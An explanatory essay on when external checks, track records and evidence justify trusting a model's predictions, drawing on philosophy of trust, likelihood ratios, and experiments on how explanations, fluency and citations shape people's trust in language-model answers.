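# Whether External Checks Justify Trust in a Model's Predictions

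## What trust, prediction and external check mean

A predictive model is a computer program that takes a description of a case and returns an answer about it. Engineers build most of today's models by machine learning, which means they fit the program to many examples with known answers instead of writing its rules by hand. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are built in a similar way and return text. A prediction is any answer that the model computes rather than looks up, whether or not it concerns the future.

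An external check compares a model's prediction with evidence the model did not produce, such as a laboratory measurement. A model's reliability is the share of its predictions that are correct over a stated range of cases. Suppose a model that predicts whether chemical compounds dissolve in water has a reliability of 70%. It predicts that a new compound will dissolve, and a chemist has to decide whether to plan an experiment on that basis or test the compound first. If the test agrees with the prediction, the chemist has more reason to believe it. How much more reason does the test provide, and does any of it carry over to the next compound, which nobody will test?

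### Trust and reliance

The chemist takes a risk by acting on the prediction, because the experiment will fail if the compound does not dissolve. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats this kind of risk as a precondition of trust. Someone who is already sure of the answer, or who would lose nothing from a wrong prediction, does not need to trust the model.

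Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray them, as a friend could. Trust between people therefore involves more than reliance, and Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, mention responsibility, commitment and goodwill as candidates for what it adds. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could have any of these. The chemist does not need to settle this, because whether a compound dissolves does not depend on the goodwill of a solubility model. Empirical researchers distinguish trust from reliance differently. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats reliance as behaviour, meaning what a person does after handing over a task, which may or may not follow from trust. A chemist whose employer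 requires the use of the model may rely on it without trusting it.

Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it even though it may be wrong. The trust is justified if the person has good reasons to think the prediction is correct, though good reasons do not guarantee that it is. The Stanford entry distinguishes trust based on good evidence from trust in someone who is in fact trustworthy, and a person can have the first without the second. A person can also trust a good model for the wrong reason. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. The model happens to be good, since developers who can afford a polished interface can often afford to build a good model too. To detect such cases, they propose measuring how much people trust a model, making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again. If it does not change, the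 model's quality did not produce it.

### Opacity

Understanding how a model reached its answer would be one source of good reasons to trust it, but nobody fully understands this for most modern models. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any group of people to retrace. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses that opacity in this sense depends on what a particular person knows, so a program can be opaque to its user but clear to its author. Knowing every relevant element of an essentially opaque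 process is impossible in practice, because people have limited time, money and computing power.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) divide Humphreys' "know" into two requirements: having access to the steps of a process, and being able to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. If the solubility model is a neural network, its developers may well meet the first requirement, because they can print all its internal numbers and every multiplication that leads from the compound's formula to the answer. But no human could work through the list and judge whether it amounts to sound chemistry.

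Whether this rules out justified trust is a new form of an old question. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long asked whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to know that its display is accurate. Durán and Formanek argue that inspecting a simulation cannot establish its reliability, so procedures outside the simulation must do so. They call this view computational reliabilism. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, agree about prediction. In their account, belief in a model's output is justified by the model's record against the phenomenon, not by its internal organisation. They deny that the same record supports claims about mechanism. If an accurate model predicts that a compound dissolves, a chemist may believe the prediction, but cannot yet conclude that the molecular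 feature behind it is what makes the compound dissolve.

### Checked and unchecked outputs

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once people use it. The two are easy to confuse because a successful check seems to justify both.

When the chemist tests the compound, the result is direct evidence about the prediction for that compound. If the test were infallible, the chemist could ignore the model, because the belief would rest on the test alone. A checked output therefore requires little trust in the model. The Stanford entry makes a similar point about people: past some point, the more one monitors somebody, the less one trusts them. When answers are hard to find but easy to check, a model can be useful even if its users check every output. But a solubility model is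 meant to reduce laboratory work, so a chemist who still has to test every compound gains little from it.

To believe an untested prediction, a user has to generalize from the cases that were checked. Jacovi and colleagues describe this as trust in the evaluation. The user must assume that the recorded answers are right, that the tested cases resemble the ones to come and will continue to, and that the score measures what the user cares about. These assumptions can fail even when every individual check is sound. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It sorted 94% of the held-out messages correctly, but its answers depended on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test correctly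 confirmed each right answer but gave no reason to expect right answers about messages from other sources.

An overall score can also hide differences between cases. The solubility model might be right on 90% of small molecules and 50% of large ones. If the test had equal numbers of each, the model would score 70% overall, but its prediction for a chemist's large molecule would be no more reliable than a coin toss. Jacovi and colleagues conclude from a similar example that trust in a model's correctness is less about its general performance than about the user's ability to tell where it will be right and where wrong.

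### What each kind of check compares

| Check | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Measurement | A prediction about a compound with an instrument's reading for that compound |
| Held-out record | Predictions with known answers that the developers kept out of the training data |
| Source document | A statement with the text of the document that should support it |
| Running code | What a program written by the model does with what its tests require |
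| Proof checker | Each step of a formal proof with the rules of logic |
| Second opinion | An answer with the answer of another person or model to the same question |

Of these checks, only the measurement involves the compound itself, and instruments err too. Comparing the output with a source document won't catch a mistake the model copied from that document. A test run covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and if the same model wrote the tests, the expected results are not external evidence. A second opinion is less useful the more its errors overlap with the model's.

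The proof checker makes the strictest comparison in the table, and a recent case shows what it can verify. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. A small program called the kernel checks it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel starts from basic axioms and verifies that the argument has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

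The kernel cannot compare the theorem with what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so it would accept a flawless proof of a slightly different statement. People had to make that comparison separately, and according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, the Lean community confirmed that the formal statement was the right one. Dozens of participants also compiled the files independently and obtained the same proof. The result is a clear case of justified belief in something that no human can survey. It also fits Oh and Jin's restriction. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports the mathematician James Maynard's observation that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true.

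### Evidence before the answer and evidence after it

Grounding means tying an output to evidence, either before or after the model answers. People can add evidence to the model's input beforehand. The chemist, for example, might supply the measured solubilities of similar compounds along with the new formula. When a system finds such records or documents and adds them to the input, the step is called retrieval. People can also compare the model's answer with evidence afterward, as the chemist does by testing the compound.

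An external check sorts a model's answers into those that pass and those that fail, without changing them. Giving the model evidence beforehand, which does change its answers, is not an external check. The evidence may raise the share of right answers, perhaps from 70% to 80%, but it doesn't tell the chemist which ones are right, and any of them may still conflict with the evidence in the input. Many systems do both, retrieving documents first and then comparing the answer with them.

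### How much one agreement is worth

A passed check makes an answer more likely to be right, and how much more likely depends on how often wrong answers also pass. The standard measure of this in medicine is the likelihood ratio, which *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines as the probability of a test result in people who have the disease divided by its probability in people who do not. For a model's outputs, the ratio is the frequency of a sign, such as a passed check, among correct outputs divided by its frequency among wrong ones.

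Suppose that the laboratory test agrees with 95% of the model's right predictions and with 10% of its wrong ones. The 10% is the test's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it lets through. The likelihood ratio of an agreement is then

0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

To apply it, Deeks and Altman use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

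- odds before the test: 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33
- odds after an agreement: 2.33 × 9.5 ≈ 22.2
- probability after an agreement: 22.2 / (1 + 22.2) ≈ 0.96

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 predictions, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Of these, 665 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones pass the test, so about 96% of the 695 that pass are right. Of the 305 that fail, 35 are right, or about 11%. A chemist who acts only on predictions that pass will be wrong about once in 23 times, rather than three times in ten.

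The 95% agreement rate for correct predictions accounts for little of this increase by itself. If the test agreed with 80% of wrong predictions instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 9.5 to about 1.2, and agreement would raise the chance that a prediction is correct only from 70% to 73%. The result also depends on the model's accuracy before the test. For a model that is right on one compound in five, agreement from the original test would raise that chance from 20% to about 70%, which is the better model's accuracy without any test. Deeks and Altman give a similar example, in which a history of very heavy smoking has a likelihood ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease and raises a patient's probability of having it from 10% to 69%. They count ratios above 10 as strong evidence in most circumstances, so the solubility test falls just short.

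The two percentages also give the test's error rates. Since a compound either dissolves or does not, the test agrees with a wrong prediction only when the test is also wrong. It therefore errs on 5% of the compounds that the model gets right and 10% of those that the model gets wrong, so the test and the model share some of their errors.

The 96% applies to the compound that was tested. For the next compound, the chemist has the model's prediction but no test result, so the chance that the prediction is right is still about 70%. The agreement adds one success to the model's record, but if the 70% came from 70 right answers in 100 trials, the record is now 71 in 101, or 70.3%.

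## Why fluent answers are believed, and how belief based on checks differs

A chemist who doubts a solubility prediction can test the compound, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a tax rule often has only the answer's text to go on. Readers can easily judge a text's fluency, meaning how easily and convincingly it reads, and they may take it as a sign of accuracy. Fluency would be a useful sign only if it were rarer among wrong answers than right ones, and modern language models' wrong answers read about as well as their right ones.

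### Ease of processing and judged truth

Psychologists study a broader phenomenon called processing fluency. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* defines it as the feeling of ease or effort that comes with mental work such as perceiving, recalling or deciding. It can be perceptual (how easily people recognise what is in front of them) or conceptual (how easily they take in its meaning).

Even perceptual fluency, such as the ease of reading a statement, affects belief, although it has nothing to do with whether the statement is true. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements on a white background, some in black and others in hard-to-read yellow. People judged the yellow statements to be true about as often as chance would predict, and the black statements more often than that, regardless of whether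 they were true.

Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a statement, a tendency known as the truth effect. According to *Is it all about the feeling?*, researchers first demonstrated it in 1977 and have replicated it more than 50 times. *Illusory implications* describes two kinds of explanation. The psychologist Gilbert proposed that people at first believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. Other theorists think that repetition makes a statement easier to process and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The second explanation also fits Reber and Schwarz's result, since their participants saw each statement only once and only the ease of reading varied.

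In ordinary conversation, it is often sensible to trust a fluent speaker. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, note that fluent speech usually goes together with familiarity, honesty and competence. A person who can easily explain why a compound dissolves has probably studied some chemistry. But people also trust fluent speech when the fluency has some other cause. They respond similarly to confidence. In a mock trial cited in the paper, jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible and more expert.

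Fluency does not always determine what people believe. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people judged the truth of statements from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Some statements came with a picture that provided no evidence for them but presumably made them easier to process. The source's credibility affected how true people judged the statements to be, but the pictures did not. Readers of a chatbot's answer often can't judge the source's credibility, because a single answer may blend material from experts, from laypeople and from no identifiable source.

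### How much evidence fluency provides

The likelihood ratio, which measured the value of the chemist's laboratory test, can also measure the value of fluency. Suppose the solubility model writes a short justification for each prediction, and that 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones read fluently. Then:

- likelihood ratio of a fluent answer: 0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 1.03
- odds after reading it: 2.33 × 1.03 ≈ 2.41
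- probability that it is right: 2.41 / (1 + 2.41) ≈ 0.71

Reading a fluent answer should therefore raise the chemist's confidence from 70% to about 71%. Agreement with the laboratory test, whose likelihood ratio was 9.5, raised it to 96%.

A clumsy answer would be more informative. Of 1,000 answers, 29 would read badly, 14 of them right and 15 wrong, so a clumsy answer would have only about a 48% chance of being right. A reader would have good reason to distrust clumsy answers, but would rarely see one.

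Fluency used to be a better sign of accuracy than it is now. Early machine translation systems often produced bad grammar and wrong meanings together. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) found 434 fluent but inaccurate translations among 43,911 segments from a 2016 competition, or about 1%. They expected the problem to grow because the neural systems then replacing older ones produced more fluent text, which was sometimes unrelated to the original.

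Martindale and Carpuat also ran a small experiment on how such errors affect trust. They showed 89 people five machine translations of news passages. Participants rated their trust in the system after each translation, then saw a human translation of the same passage and rated the system again. The groups differed only in the fourth passage, where one group saw a good translation, another a clumsy one, and another a fluent one with the wrong meaning. The clumsy translation cut average trust from 3.50 to 2.31. The fluent mistranslation lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation.

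Participants had the human translation on the screen as an external check, but it apparently did little to lower the trust of those who had just read a fluent mistranslation. Martindale and Carpuat did not ask whether these participants had noticed the conflict between the two texts, and they used only one example of each kind of error. Still, readers can't use a check to correct a belief unless they make the comparison.

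### What explanations add

Language models usually give reasons for their answers. Unlike smooth prose, reasons could help a reader spot a mistake, because someone who follows a bad argument may see where it goes wrong. Several experiments have tested how often this happens.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read three language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Steyvers and colleagues scored these estimates by how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78.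 So the models contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and much of it did not reach the readers.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanation for 179 participants. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The briefest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest versions, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

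People did give lower estimates after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. All three models are now old, and the questions were hard enough that the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not make the remaining ones easier to spot.

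In a larger controlled experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether including an explanation changes which answers people accept. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes how 308 participants each saw eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with answers from a fictional system called Theta. Each answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. Nobody told them that half of Theta's answers were wrong.

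When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed with the wrong answers more often than the right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The explanations also raised people's confidence in both kinds of answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared different types of explanation. They recruited high school graduates and showed them answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were five conditions with 25 people in each:

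- the answer alone
- the answer with an argument for it
- the answer with arguments for and against it
- the answer with the model's full reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering
- the answer with a summary of that trace

Participants accepted 57.3% of answers shown alone and 66.0% of answers shown with an argument in their favour. Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

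The study's own figures fit this conclusion poorly. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, compared with 43.9% for a one-sided argument, 41.9% for a reasoning trace and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the participants knew too little to judge a bare answer. That may well be true, but it would mean the explanations gave them some basis for judging.

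The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. People accepted more wrong answers, but these made up a smaller share of all the answers they accepted. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, at 54.0%.

These differences are also uncertain. Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between two conditions would typically vary by about 7 percentage points by chance. The 3.8-point rise in accepted errors is well within that range, and the 7.3-point drop with two-sided arguments is about as large as the chance variation. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that an explanation can carry some information for readers who partly understand the subject, though much less than its persuasiveness suggests.

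### Citations that people open and citations that they only see

A link to a source, unlike an explanation, gives the reader a way to check an answer externally. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to answers without explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. When the answers also had explanations, sources helped less, and people still agreed with 76.9% of the wrong answers.

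Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and depending on the condition, participants opened one in 22% to 28% of cases. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Some of this difference may be because careful people click more. People who opened a source also took longer, about 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.1 for the others. Even after opening a source, people still accepted Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of chatbots' sources.

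The sources also raised participants' confidence in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. This effect had little to do with the sources' content, and several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

A direct way to test this is to attach irrelevant sources to an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Some of those shown citations got web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while the rest got pages drawn at random from the citations for other people's questions.

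Ding and colleagues report that people rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations had no more effect than one. A random web page doesn't support an answer, so any trust it adds must come from the citation's appearance. Even the relevant pages played no part in producing the answers, because the search came afterwards.

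Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, which takes about a second. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. When they looked at random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This doesn't prove that looking removed the citations' effect on trust, because people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look.

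If a system attaches citations to all its answers, right and wrong, then the presence of a citation is a feature of style, like good grammar, and doesn't help a reader tell which answers are right (its likelihood ratio is 1). A citation becomes evidence only when someone compares the source with the claim.

Someone else can make the comparison and tell the reader the result. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question, one based on better source material. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with truthful notes about the answers' quality. The notes listed the passages that supported an answer, warned that it had no traceable origin, or indicated whether it covered the topic broadly. Workers preferred the better-sourced answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with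 them.

The comments that workers left help explain the low starting figure. They often preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or offered more practical advice, and specific examples made an answer seem trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. One worker judged an answer's quoted sources by their appearance, writing that they "look authoritative". The notes worked because they were true. Łajewska and Balog did not test false notes, and a reader who never opens the passages could not tell them from true ones. The sample was also small. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

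People check much more when the evidence is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Two documents with the relevant evidence were one click away in the same window. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants chose to use the system's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Adding an explanation did not significantly change how often they relied on the system, but it reduced checking. 83% of people who saw no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one.

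Every group in the experiment had access to the documents, so we can't tell how much of this success was due to having them. Participants also saw a certainty score for each verdict, and they relied more on verdicts with high scores.

We can assess a reader's decision to accept an answer as we would the chemist's laboratory test, by dividing the rate at which the reader accepts right answers by the rate at which they accept wrong ones.

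| Experiment | What readers had | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Kim and colleagues | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
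| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence in the same window | 73.4% | 35.7% | 2.06 |

The ratios are only roughly comparable, because the three experiments used different questions and Warren and colleagues' participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. But all are far below the laboratory test's 9.5. If a chemist could judge the solubility model's answers as well as Warren and colleagues' participants judged verdicts, an answer the chemist accepted would have about an 83% chance of being right, up from 70%. With a ratio near 1, the chance would stay close to 70%.

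People with experience in evaluation may still believe fluent wrong answers when checking is laborious. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and found wrong answers credible when these were well-formed and had plausible citations.

### Contradictions within an answer

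Contradictions in an answer are more informative than its fluency. If an answer contradicts itself, at least one of its statements must be false, and a reader can discover this without outside evidence. For example, Theta's wrong answer to the question about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half.

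Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of their 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. If these rates held for the solubility model's justifications, a contradiction would show that the answer was wrong, but 75% of the justifications for wrong answers would contain no contradiction. The absence of a contradiction would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, and would raise the probability that an answer is right from 70% to about 76%. Twelve explanations of each kind are too few to establish such rates. Kim and colleagues obtained the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to justify a wrong answer, and the explanations a model gives for its spontaneous mistakes may contain contradictions more or less often.

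Readers made some use of this evidence. They agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent, but still agreed with 69.7% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves within a single paragraph.

Looking for contradictions is not an external check, because it compares the output only with itself. A false account that hangs together will pass.

### Plausibility in place of evaluation

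The objection so far has been that fluency doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a more radical objection, which would apply even if a model were never wrong. They use "Epistemia" to mean a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues start from how language models produce text. A model computes which words are likely to follow the words so far, and in their view nothing in this computation distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. A search engine lists documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot gives a finished answer, so the user gets an answer without judging anything. This happens whatever the error rate, so they hold that Epistemia persists even when a system is accurate. They expect better models to make it worse, because more persuasive answers give people less reason to evaluate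 them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also distinguish Epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. Calling trust excessive assumes that the system could deserve some trust. They argue that a language model cannot deserve any, because it has no means of forming, holding or revising beliefs.

One reply comes from computational reliabilism, the view that a system's reliability can justify belief in its outputs. Suppose a chatbot has answered 10,000 questions about drug interactions, and pharmacists checked all the answers and found 99% of them correct. Another pharmacist who knows this record has a good reason to accept the chatbot's next answer to a similar question without evaluating it, because other people have evaluated its past answers. This holds even though the chatbot has no beliefs, since people reasonably rely on thermometers, which have none either.

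This reply seems right, and it means that Epistemia cannot be a defect in every case of relying on a fluent system. But it applies only to people whose belief depends on the system's record. Suppose a second chatbot writes just as well and is right 60% of the time. Someone who would believe both equally is relying on fluency, and is lucky to be using the better one. Jacovi and colleagues' proposal to make a model worse and see whether trust falls would show this reliance on fluency. Even people who know a record may not go by it. *Make It Short and Easy* reports that the simplicity of people's usernames affected how trustworthy others found them, over and above their objective reputation.

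The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured in language models distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better than human readers did. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore also go too far in claiming, as a premise of Epistemia, that these models have no internal signal of uncertainty at all. Such a probability may not be a belief, but developers can use it to flag answers that are more likely to be wrong. Part of the gap between how convincing an answer is and how likely it is to be right therefore comes from how systems present their answers, and better design could narrow it.

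The remaining objection is more about people's habits than about whether any single belief is justified. Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry that users will become passive and stop scrutinising answers. The pharmacist can reasonably accept a particular answer without checking it because other pharmacists checked 10,000 earlier ones. If they all stopped checking, the record would become less and less informative about the chatbot's current answers.

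## The argument from a good record to justified belief

The pharmacist who accepts a chatbot's next answer because other pharmacists found 99% of its earlier answers correct relies on an argument with three premises:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs.
2. External evidence shows that this model is such a process.
3. The new answer falls within the range of cases for which the evidence showed this.

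If all three premises are true, the pharmacist is justified in believing the new answer even though nobody has checked it or can follow how the chatbot computed it. Philosophers have objected to each premise. Most of the objections reduce the number of cases the argument covers. Some defeat stronger conclusions that people draw from the same record, for example that the model describes the world truly.

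### Belief from a reliable process

The first premise comes from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of justification. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a lucky cup from an unreliable machine is no reason to expect another.

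Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations. They define computational reliabilism as the view that a belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. A simulation is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if it is occasionally wrong.

Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. A chemist who followed a solubility model on a whim would have justified beliefs as long as the model was reliable. Durán and Formanek find this unsuitable for science because it cannot explain why scientists take the trouble to test their models. They also require researchers who consider a testing method reliable to give reasons for thinking so. The second premise is therefore about what the evidence shows as well as what the model is like.

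The requirement leads to a regress. A simulation may depend on a random number generator, whose reliability depends on statistical tests, whose reliability depends on mathematics, and so on. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. But a chemist faces the same regress when trusting a laboratory test because someone calibrated the instrument against a reference sample, so the regress gives no special reason to doubt models.

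### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation establishes that its results match measurements of the real system. A program can pass verification and still make wrong predictions if the equations are wrong, so only validation is an external check on its predictions.

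The second source is robustness analysis, in which researchers compare several models that make different simplifications. If all the models give the same result, that result is less likely to be a by-product of one model's simplifications. Durán and Formanek mention a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one that represented the Italian population in great detail and one that modelled a set of linked populations. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they are likely to share mistakes.

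The third source is a history of successful and unsuccessful use. This includes the history of a program's methods, since programmers tend to keep methods that work and drop those that fail. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. They rank verification and validation above it but give no way to measure how much each source contributes.

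### From simulations to machine learning

Not all of these sources carry over easily to machine learning. A climate simulation implements equations from physics, so programmers can check it against those equations. A neural network that predicts solubility does not implement such equations, because its developers fitted it to examples.

Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, an unpublished manuscript from 2023, therefore proposed a broader set of "reliability indicators", which Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, develops further. They fall into three groups:

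- technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates and tolerance of new conditions
- scientific practice, meaning how well the system incorporates established concepts, theories and expert knowledge
- social assessment, in which scientists and others debate the results, try to replicate them, and accept or reject them

The meaning of reliability also changed between the two works. In the manuscript it was a frequency, the share of outputs that have scientific value. In the 2026 chapter it is a propensity to give true outputs "across an appropriate range of cases", which a track record alone does not establish. Suppose a model is right about 95 of 100 tested compounds, all of them easy. Its frequency of success is 95%, but its propensity to be right about ordinary compounds is lower. The choice between the two definitions matters for the argument from a good record, though Durán regards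 it as unproblematic for the chapter's purposes. The next answer is not part of the record, so the record can only be evidence of a propensity that extends to that answer.

Durán uses a notorious case to argue that accuracy is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs. Of these, 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network distinguished the two groups with a score of 0.954. This score is the area under a curve, and it measures the chance that the network rates a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. Durán misreads it as meaning that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell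 to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of facial features, however accurate the network is, because criminality is a social and legal concept and the network incorporates nothing that is known about it. The conclusion is right, but the reason conflicts with reliabilism. If a network correctly identified criminals across an appropriate range of people, a reliabilist would have to call it reliable, whether or not its designers had used any criminology. The lack of theory matters instead as evidence about the range over which the network is accurate. Little that is known about crime suggests that faces reveal it, so the network more probably responded to some difference in how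 the two sets of photographs were taken or chosen, in which case its accuracy would not extend to other photographs.

### Agreement with observations and the truth of a model

The best-known attack on the second premise predates deep learning. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) criticised geologists and government agencies for calling models "verified" and "validated". Some of these models predicted how radioactive waste would behave under Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

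Their first point is that correct predictions do not prove a model true. Someone says that if it rains tomorrow, they will stay at home and revise a paper. The next day they are at home revising it. It does not follow that it is raining, because they may have stayed in for another reason. Inferring the rain would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A true model of groundwater would predict the observed water levels, but concluding that a model is true because it predicts them would be the same fallacy.

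A false model can fit the data because different models can produce the same output, and because two errors within one model can cancel out. If two rival models predict the same water level, measuring that level is equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the measurement gives no reason to prefer either. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observations confirms a model only partially. More matching observations, and more varied ones, make it more probable that the model is sound, but never certain.

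This means we can't infer from a model's good record that the model is true. But the second premise is only that the model mostly gives right answers over some range, which is a much weaker claim. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well, although it was wrong about how they move. An astronomer who knew its record had good reason to believe its prediction of where Mars would be next month, but not to believe that Mars circles the Earth.

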